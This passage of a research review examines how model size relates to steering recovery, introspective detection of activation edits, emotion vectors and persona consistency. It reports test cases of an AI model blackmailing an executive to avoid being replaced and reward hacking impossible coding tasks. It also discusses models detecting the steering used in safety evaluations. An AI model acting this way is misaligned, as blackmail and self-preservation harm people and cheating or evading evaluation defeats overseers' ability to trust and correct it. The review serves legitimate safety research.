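The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. Their results also don't show a steady rise with size, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model stayed below 1 percent, like the 2-billion one. Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1, so the two Llama models differ in more than size.

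The researchers also steered the 70-billion-parameter model at an earlier point than the others, at layer 33 of 80 (about 41 percent of the way through), compared with 48 to 62 percent for the other models. They chose layer 33 because it gave clearer recoveries, and they suspect that an earlier edit leaves more layers in which to correct it. This choice may therefore explain part of the gap between the models.

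The judge also missed any model that drifted back to the topic without saying so. The way the researchers set the steering strength could hide this too. If a model resisted the steering without saying so, its first attempts would score higher, and the researchers would have to steer it harder to bring the average down to 30. They tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it gave an average of 8.2 out of 10 to answers that a human rater scored at 3.3, so they used no figures from it.

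Announced restarts are too rare to explain much of the difference in steerability between large and small models. Even if every restart raised the score from 0 to 90, a restart rate of 3.8 percent would change the average by only about 3.4 points.

### Asking a model whether someone has edited it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect an edit to their activations. To get a vector for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded the model's activation in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations in some trials, a method called concept injection, and left the model alone in others. The prompt explained that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asked whether the model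 detected one and what it was about.

A trial counts as a success if the model says it detects something before mentioning the concept, names the concept correctly, and stays coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors into Opus 4.1 did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its result.

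Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the test, but among the other Claude models, success did not closely follow capability. The comparison also does not measure the effect of parameter count, because Anthropic does not publish these models' sizes. Versions post-trained to avoid refusals sometimes did better than the standard ones, though several gave many false alarms.

Larger open models detect injections about as well but are worse at naming the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of coherent answers and Llama in 4.3 to 31.7 percent, with no false alarms in 80 control runs. Neither model named the correct concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer, and about three-quarters of Qwen's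 wrong guesses were "apple". This suggests that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

A LessWrong forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no effect in the same Llama model. The disagreement may be partly due to scoring, since the post's author used a strict rule, whereas Lederman and Mahowald counted any claim of detection and left out incoherent answers.

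Even a correct "yes" doesn't show that the model can tell an edit from other unusual conditions. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a topic, without editing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text did this" as a third answer, neither model reliably separated the two cases. In small models, the yes-or-no question may not measure detection at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the extra "yes" answers in these models entirely to a general shift toward agreement.

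### The same model can pass or fail with a different prompt

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a stricter setup with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added the concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about an injection. To answer correctly, the model had to use traces of the edit in its stored results for the earlier tokens.

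With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information about earlier activations could reach later tokens and summarized Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent with an injection but only to 0.8 percent without one. They also read out intermediate layers and found a strong "yes" signal that faded in the last two or three layers, so the model's information about the edit seldom reached its answer.

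The document's content explains only part of the effect. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether a concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than the informative document. Injections also shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

Two larger models of almost the same size reacted to the document in opposite ways. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50 percent. With the document, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 75.2 percent without the document to 37.9 percent with it. Singh and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection under their prompts. A single prompt is therefore a poor basis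 for comparing models of different sizes.

### Detection appears with preference training

The clearest evidence on training comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026), which tested the published training stages of a single model, OLMo-3.1-32B, so size stayed fixed. The base model often claimed to detect injections, even in control trials. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers did not fix this. The ability to tell injections from controls first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

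The researchers then ran their own versions of this training, starting from the fine-tuned model. The table gives the rate of claimed detection with an injection minus the rate without one. A difference of zero means the model can't tell the two cases apart.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Published model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
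| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| Preference training on pairs of answers | +14.4 |
| Preference training with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference training with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability, so the contrast within each pair seems to be essential. The subject matter of the pairs was less important, since training on any one domain worked to some extent and no domain was necessary. Why the contrast leads to detection is still unknown.

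Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. Many features in the layers just after the edit respond to the injected vector and inhibit a group of "gate" features in later layers. These gates normally push the answer toward "no". If the injection inhibits them enough, the model answers "yes". This circuit is absent in the base model, where the main gate responds only weakly to an injection.

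Post-training can also hide the ability. Weakening the Gemma model's learned tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. In another test, a single extra vector trained to bring out detection raised it by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set and caused no false alarms. Changes like these within one model are larger than most of the differences between models of different sizes.

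### Tests across sizes

The blog post *Introspection at scale* provides the simplest evidence for an effect of size. It covers six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and reports, from 24,600 trials, that detection of edits rises cleanly from 3 billion parameters upward. But this trend covers only four concepts and appears after the author accounts for differences in post-training.

Tests from the second half of 2026 show no steady trend with model size. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues tested six models that process both images and text. They set the injected vector's strength as a share of activation length and chose the best layer and strength for each model. They also measured how often the vector made the model say the concept when the prompt didn't ask about injected thoughts.

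| Model | Parameters | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | Says the concept without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3 | 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |

An 8-billion-parameter model reported injections most often, but another model of the same size reported them in fewer than 9 percent of trials. Only Gemma-3 named the injected concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than steering alone would explain. The larger Qwen3.5 model detected injections far more often than the smaller one, but the two models have different architectures, and the researchers steered the larger one harder.

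Small models can do well on the more specific task of locating an injected concept. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions and asked the model which one it was, with "none" as another possible answer. Guessing among the positions would be right 10 percent of the time. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters found the right position in 54 percent of injected trials, a Llama model with 8 billion in 44 percent, and a Gemma model with 12 billion in 66 percent. These figures overstate typical accuracy because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

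In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for models of similar size. Across eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, the models' reports did not distinguish edited from unedited runs, scoring 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ferrara used many kinds of edit and asked whether anything had changed during ordinary benchmark questions, whereas Zou and colleagues asked where the edit was and tuned the edits to be easy to locate. After fine-tuning for the task, a model in Ferrara's tests reported edits almost perfectly, so small models can learn this skill even if they don't show it by default.

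In a related experiment, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a character cares about the noise or price of a washing machine. Models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose correctly, but only the largest began to describe the new preferences accurately without being trained to do so. However, the 14-billion-parameter model also described them much better when the researchers trained only its earlier layers. A model may need to store the information early enough for later layers to put it into words, and size may be only one way to do this.

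### Consequences for control

Detecting an edit and resisting it are separate abilities. A model can restart its answer because its text has gone off topic, without detecting the edit. It can also report an edit while its output is still affected by it. Zou and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which training models to detect steering did not automatically make them resist it.

Recovery could protect a model against an attacker who edits its activations, but it could also weaken an edit that a developer makes for safety, because the model cannot tell the two apart. Recovery at the measured rate is a small problem for developers and a weak defense against attackers, since models announced no recovery in more than 96 of every 100 steered runs. The rate may be even lower for character traits. The researchers left out abstract latents because models struggle to recognize such steering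 as abnormal, and a sycophantic answer stays on topic. They have not yet tested steering toward harmful content or dishonesty.

Detection matters most for safety tests, because researchers have proposed steering models to behave as they would outside a test, and a model that detects the steering could make the results misleading. Current evidence suggests that models detect steering much less often when the prompt doesn't mention the possibility. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Competing content also reduces detection. In Gemma-3, detection fell from 44.7 to 15.3 percent when the picture showed an unrelated object instead of plain gray.

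These rates may not hold for the strongest current models, since Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and Opus 4.1 from 2025. A change in preference training could also raise detection rates without any increase in size. Reading a model's activations is a more reliable way to detect an edit than asking the model. In two of Ferrara's models, a simple probe identified edited runs with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy, while the models' answers were no better than chance.

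## Are emotion-like representations stronger in larger models?

The experiments on detecting and resisting edits used vectors for unrelated concepts such as dust and body positions. Emotion concepts can be compared more systematically because several teams have measured the same kind of vector in models of different sizes. They found that some measures increase with size, mainly among small models, while others barely change. But the comparisons across the widest range of sizes cover how models represent emotions, not how strongly those representations affect behavior.

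### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of this work builds on a study of one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the model representing 171 emotion concepts, such as happy, calm and desperate. They first had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.

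The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, since the emotion should be apparent by then. They then averaged these results over all the stories for each emotion. As with the sycophancy vector, they subtracted a comparison average, here the average across all emotions.

The vectors still contained some features unrelated to emotion. To remove these, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text and found the directions in which they varied most, keeping enough to cover half of the variation. They then subtracted the part of each emotion vector v that lay along these directions, replacing v with v − (v · p)p for each direction p of length 1. The main results were similar without this step.

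The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between versions of the message. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

To test whether emotion vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from formatting data to defrauding elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and repeated the test while adding an emotion vector at the tokens describing half of the activities, at a strength of half the normal activation length. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if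 two activities had the same initial score and only one was steered, the model would choose the steered one about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 percent with "hostile".

The researchers tried 35 vectors this way. Those whose activity best predicted the model's preferences without steering also changed those preferences most when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

### Blackmail and cheating

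In a test of misbehavior, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that without steering, the model resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time across a set of such scenarios. Goldenberg and Gross's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering the other way reduced it to 0. These rates come from an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

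Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

The researchers found similar effects on reward hacking in programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Reward hacking here means passing a task's tests with a trick that doesn't solve the task. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Subtracting "calm" increased cheating as much as adding "desperate" did. It also filled the model's text with outbursts in capital letters, while the text with "desperate" added sometimes stayed composed and methodical. An emotion vector can therefore change what a model does without leaving visible emotion in its writing. The researchers also report that emotion vectors affect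 how often the model is sycophantic.

### What the Claude study leaves open

The study covers a single model of undisclosed size, so it can't show an effect of scale. The researchers also didn't find a persistent emotional state in the assistant character. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. When Claude writes a story about a frightened character, they track the character's fear and may return to the assistant's own tone when the story ends. Attention still gives the model access to earlier tokens, so earlier emotional content can affect later text even if no emotional state stays active. A reading of an emotion vector therefore describes one moment in a conversation and may be out of date a few sentences later.

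Goldenberg and Gross argue that the vectors represent emotion concepts but are not functional emotions. In people, an emotion also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for a while, and they see nothing comparable in the model. They may be wrong about attention, because a transformer's attention weights depend on its activations, so adding an emotion vector could well change them. Developers can use the vectors to control a model whether or not the vectors count as functional emotions.

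### The same emotions at three model sizes

The closest test of scale is Hollowell's October study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026). It applies the same method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell ran all six models on the same 205,200 stories, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences in the models' writing ability could not affect the vectors. The vectors came from about two-thirds of the way through each model.

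The analysis uses principal components. The first is the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In Claude, the first component runs roughly from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separates serene emotions from intense ones. These match two dimensions from psychology, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Hollowell compared the positions of 45 emotions on the two components with people's ratings of the same emotions.

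| Gemma 2 model | First component's share of variance | First component's correlation with valence ratings | Second component's correlation with arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 |

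The correlation with valence ratings stays between 0.71 and 0.78. Increasing model size from 2 to 27 billion parameters raises it by only about 0.01, while instruction tuning raises it by 0.05 to 0.06 at each size. Both changes are below 0.15, the smallest difference Hollowell decided in advance to count.

The first component's share of the variance falls as models get larger, by 4.9 percentage points in the base models and 4.6 in the tuned ones. Hollowell had registered a prediction of a modest rise before extracting vectors from the five models not covered in an earlier study. The fall is about 39 times its standard error, so chance differences between stories can't explain it.

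Valence's share of the variance can shrink without valence becoming weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's emotion vectors have 3 units of variance along the valence axis and 7 units in all other directions combined, so valence's share is 30 percent. If the variance in the other directions grows to 8.5 units, valence's share falls to 26 percent even though valence has not changed.

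In the larger Gemma models, the variance is spread over more directions. Hollowell measured this with the participation ratio, where each λ is the variance along one component:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance and 10 if ten components share it equally. It rises from 6.9 to 8.4 in the base models and from 6.9 to 8.3 in the tuned ones. The emotions did not become easier to tell apart, although the higher ratio would fit the idea that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, with more ways to distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. Hollowell used a simple classifier to pick the right emotion out of 171 for new stories. From the smallest model to the largest, its accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points in the base models and fell by 0.3 points in the tuned ones.

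The result for arousal is less certain. Its correlation with human ratings rises by 0.17 in the base models and 0.22 in the tuned ones, but neither rise passed the registered statistical test. The rise in the base models also depends on a rounding choice. Two-thirds of the way through the 2-billion-parameter model's 26 layers is layer 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. At layer 18, the base model's correlation is 0.656 instead of 0.499, and almost all of the rise disappears.

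### Geometry and causal strength

None of these measures shows how strongly emotion vectors affect behavior, and Hollowell did no steering. The correlations and shares of variance don't depend on the length of the vectors. If every emotion vector in a model were ten times as long, all the figures in the table would stay the same, but adding one of the vectors would be a much larger edit. A vector's effect also depends on how the later layers respond to the edit, which these measures don't capture.

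Part of the geometry comes from vocabulary alone. Hollowell built a second set of vectors from each model's embedding table, which holds the representation of each token before any layer has processed it. The first component of these vectors correlates with valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51. Hollowell also fitted a map between two models using four-fifths of the emotions, then used it to locate the remaining emotions in the second model. This worked almost without error, even between the smallest and largest base models. But when the stories for the two models covered different topics, simple word counts did about as well as the models' vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the valence and arousal axes as a sanity check, because they expect a simple word-embedding model to show similar structure.

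Small models from other families also come close to Claude on this measure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak valence correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The authors took the best layer in each model and used a different set of human ratings, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, if small open models can match a leading commercial one, the valence correlation probably has little room to grow with size.

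Their results for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. With stories by Gemma, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. With stories by Apertus, the correlation was no higher than 0.21 in either model. So if each model in a comparison writes its own stories, larger models could appear to have better internal representations only because they write better stories.

### The distillation problem

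The Gemma 2 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, even as a test of geometry. Google distilled the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, training them to reproduce a larger teacher model's next-token probabilities, but trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch. A distilled model may pick up structure from its teacher that it would not have developed on its own, which would make the three sizes look more alike than they would if trained the same way. Training from scratch could also give the largest model features that appear to come from its size.

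The sharpest difference between the models may not be due to their size. Hollowell projected each emotion vector onto the output vocabulary, using a variant of the logit lens, and found the layer at which the emotion's own word entered the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the typical emotion word was in the top 10,000 from the first layer. In both 27-billion-parameter models, it didn't enter until layer 23, exactly halfway through. Size, training from scratch or a quirk of the projection could each explain the difference.

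This objection applies less to the fall in the first component's share, because part of that fall occurs between the two distilled sizes (1.8 of the 4.9 points in the base models and 2.7 of the 4.6 in the tuned ones). Distillation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though it may have made it larger or smaller.

### Do larger models make emotions easier to read?

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) found that emotion was easier to decode from larger models. They collected about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts, some real and some rewritten or generated by a model, and sorted them into six basic emotions and a neutral class. For each model, they trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the class from the final layer's activation. They also asked the model directly which emotion each text expressed.

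| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74.0% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% | 76.8% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the probe improves by 9 percentage points in Qwen3 and 3 in Llama. The models' own answers improve much more, by 28 points in Qwen3 and 19 in Llama. In the smallest models, much of the information in the activations doesn't show up in the answers. At 8 billion parameters, the gap between the probe and the answers is less than 2 points. The larger models are mainly better at using the information when asked.

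The probe's higher accuracy on larger models may partly reflect the method. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with a larger model related to the Qwen3 models being tested. Larger models also have wider activations, which give the probe more numbers to work with. The choice of layer matters as much as some of the differences in size. A probe halfway through the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 77.6 percent, slightly better than a probe on the final layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

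Zhang and Zhong's findings are compatible with Hollowell's flat result. Most of their gains come below 4 billion parameters, and going from 3 to 8 billion in Llama adds only half a point. Hollowell's models range from 2 to 27 billion. The tasks also differ, since Zhang and Zhong classify short posts into seven classes and Hollowell classifies whole stories into 171.

Another study found no clear change over an even wider range of model sizes. Hollowell reports that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a direction for pain from 25 models and used it to separate painful sentences from matched controls. They scored the separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen painful sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen control. The scores ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 and were about equally high from 2 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and tuned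 models. But because many scores were close to the maximum of 1, the test could miss further improvement in the larger models.

### Emotion hierarchies in model outputs

The clearest growth above 8 billion parameters is in how models use emotion words. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, tested versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They gave each model 5,000 sentences, followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words as the next word. For each pair of words a and b, they then calculated:

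C(a, b) = sum over all sentences of (probability of a) × (probability of b)

Dividing C(a, b) by the total for a gives an estimate of how likely b is when a fits the sentence. The method treats a as a branch of b if this estimate is above a threshold and higher than the estimate of how likely a is when b fits. For example, "joy" is usually likely when "optimism" is, but "joy" also fits many sentences where "optimism" doesn't, so optimism becomes a branch of joy.

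The trees built in this way get larger and deeper from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no meaningful tree. The match with human categories is closest at 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared the trees with an emotion wheel, a standard grouping of emotions from psychology, and found correlations of 0.38, 0.64 and 0.51 for the three larger models in order of size. A second measure of the match gave 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55.

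These trees are weak evidence about internal states because they come from output probabilities. They also vary with the prompt: when the researchers asked the largest model to answer as a 10-year-old and then as a 70-year-old, the two trees differed in 69 connections, and most trees have only about 100. Clusters of the models' internal representations became more layered with size too, but they did not match the psychological categories.

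### Emotion steering in very small models

Emotion vectors can work in small models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, adding the vectors at every layer and setting their strength as a share of activation length. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons. In the smallest model, a version of GPT-2, Jeong steered an aggressive passage toward calm. When the strength increased from 1 to 2 percent, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 and that of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527.

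Jeong's other measure can't be compared across models. It tracks how far steering moves the activations along the emotion vector, and ranges from less than 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to more than 7,000 in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The difference comes largely from the shape of the activation space. In the tuned version of that Gemma model, even unrelated neutral sentences produce activations that point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means identical directions. Jeong therefore doesn't take the larger figures as a sign of stronger emotion representations.

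The amount of steering that made a model's text break down depended more on the model's family than on its size. At a steering strength of 5 percent, GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models still wrote coherently. The 3-billion-parameter Llama and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models became incoherent, and the Gemma 3 models repeated the same words.

Jeong also measured how distinct the emotion vectors were from one another in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and found no consistent effect of size. Among the tuned models, the average cosine similarity between emotions was 0.36 in a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.44 in a Mistral model with 7 billion and 0.49 in a Llama model with 8 billion. Lower similarity means more distinct vectors, so the smallest of the three had the most distinct ones. But each model wrote its own stories for this test, so differences in the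 stories may have affected the ranking.

### Training can change the expression of emotion at a fixed size

Post-training seems to change how active the emotion vectors are more than how they are arranged. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors came from pretraining. Post-training then made emotions such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

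Hollowell found something similar in Gemma 2. Tuning left the main measures of geometry within preset limits, but it changed how the vectors responded to neutral conversations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, responses fell most for emotions such as guilty, remorseful and nostalgic, and rose most for emotions such as resigned, docile and nervous. These changes correlated only weakly with those in the two smaller models (0.17 and 0.23). A comparison of tuned models of different sizes can therefore reflect differences in how tuning affected each one.

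Distress is a more direct example of control through training. Hollowell cites *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which evaluated expressions of distress in base and tuned Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers then used preference training to reduce these expressions. Preference training doesn't change the parameter count, so a model's size alone can't determine how much distress it expresses.

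Less distress in the text may not mean a weaker internal state. In the Claude experiments, the "desperate" vector increased cheating even when the writing stayed calm. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the representations in place and teach the model to mask them. Researchers would have to measure the vectors before and after preference training to find out whether it weakens the state itself.

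### Which of these measures grows with size?

Emotions are easier to decode from the internal states of larger models, but most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The structure of these representations also becomes more elaborate with size. Variance spreads over more directions in models up to 27 billion parameters, and emotion words form deeper hierarchies in models up to 405 billion. However, the valence axis, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, matches human ratings about as well in small models as in large ones.

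There is no good evidence that emotion steering has a stronger or weaker effect in larger models. It works in a model with 124 million parameters and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these experiments measured different behaviors. For now, a developer can expect to find readable emotion concepts in a larger model but can't predict from smaller models how strongly steering will change its behavior.

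## Do larger models keep a character more steadily?

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly follow the nearby text, so they can change within a few sentences. A model's character should last longer. Users expect an assistant that is patient in its first answer to still be patient in its fiftieth.

Researchers test how steadily a model keeps a character in three ways. Some give it the same personality questionnaire many times while changing the order or wording of the prompts. Others hold a long conversation with it and check whether the character at the end matches the one at the start. A few ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices fit together. Larger models seem to answer the questionnaires more consistently, but only if they have been trained as assistants, and size has no clear benefit in long conversations.

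### Do the answers form a pattern?

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, tested 18 models, some of which they added in a later version of the paper. They used two standard tests of the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. In both tests, one with 300 statements and the other with 44, the model rates how well each statement describes it. They put every statement into 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with various wordings of the instructions. They presented each statement separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

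Their main measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic in psychology. For a trait with k statements,

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the statements ÷ variance of the total score)

If the ratings for all the extraversion statements rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, their total varies much more than the individual ratings do, and α is close to 1; if the ratings vary independently, α is 0. A high α therefore means that the ratings change together, not that they stay the same. A model can score close to 1 even if changing its biography makes its answers to every statement more extraverted.

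Instruction tuning made a large difference. In Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, α ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 before tuning. In the tuned version of the same size, Flan-PaLM, it averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. A second measure, the correlation between a model's trait scores on the two tests, separates the effects of size and training clearly:

| Models | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
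| Llama 2 base (7B, 13B, 70B) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2-Chat (7B, 13B, 70B) | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Flan-PaLM (8B, 62B, 540B) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Making the base model ten times as large had no effect on the correlation. In the instruction-tuned chat models, it rose between 7 and 13 billion parameters but not beyond that.

The base models' scores may reflect poor instruction following more than the lack of a character, because nobody has trained these models to rate statements about themselves. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the abilities behind instruction following and language understanding also produce the more coherent personality scores.

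### Asking the same questions in a different order

A model's answers can form a pattern and still change for no good reason. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, looked for such changes in open models with 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They used the 44-statement Big Five test and a 27-statement test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model answered the questions in 250 different orders, with its earlier answers still in view. In these runs the models always chose the most likely answer, so random sampling could not cause differences.

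The answers varied less in larger models, but they still varied in the largest. For models with more than 400 billion parameters, Tosato and colleagues reported a standard deviation above 0.4 on the 5-point scale in the first version of their paper and above 0.3 in a later version. A model that answers 4 in eight out of ten orders and 5 in the other two has a standard deviation of 0.4, and one that answers 5 only once has a standard deviation of 0.3. This variation is modest for a typical question, but they stress that rare, larger deviations could matter in medical or legal uses.

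Part of the improvement with size may come from the 5-point rating scale, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. Larger models rated themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, sometimes beyond the usual human range. Answers near either end of the scale have little room to vary, so a model with more extreme scores can look steadier than it is.

Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation, rather than asking each question separately, made answers more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four above that size. Four models are a small sample, but Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, in *CAPE*, also found that conversation history made answers more consistent in the seven models they tested. They attribute this to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from text in the prompt. If that is right, large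 models give steady answers partly because they are good at matching what they have already said. The same ability could also make them build on an accidental change of character.

In tests by Tosato and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make models' answers more consistent. On the original questionnaires, it tended to increase variation in the smallest and largest reasoning models tested. On a version the researchers rewrote to suit language models, it increased variation overall. The models produced different justifications in different runs, which led to different answers.

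The software around a model may matter as well. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that trait scores were steady under neutral conditions but changed when the context included a particular location or event. The changes were limited in plain models but much larger in AutoGen, a framework for building agents, where conscientiousness fell sharply across several locations.

### Assigned personas on a knowledge test

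Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, assigned 41 personas to five models and asked them multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to social norms. The personas included a biologist, a religious person and a control with no persona. The researchers combined four ways of describing the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three levels of randomness, for a total of 48 settings.

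| Model | Average accuracy | Average difference in accuracy between two settings | Questions answered correctly at least once but not every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 99.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 52.8% |

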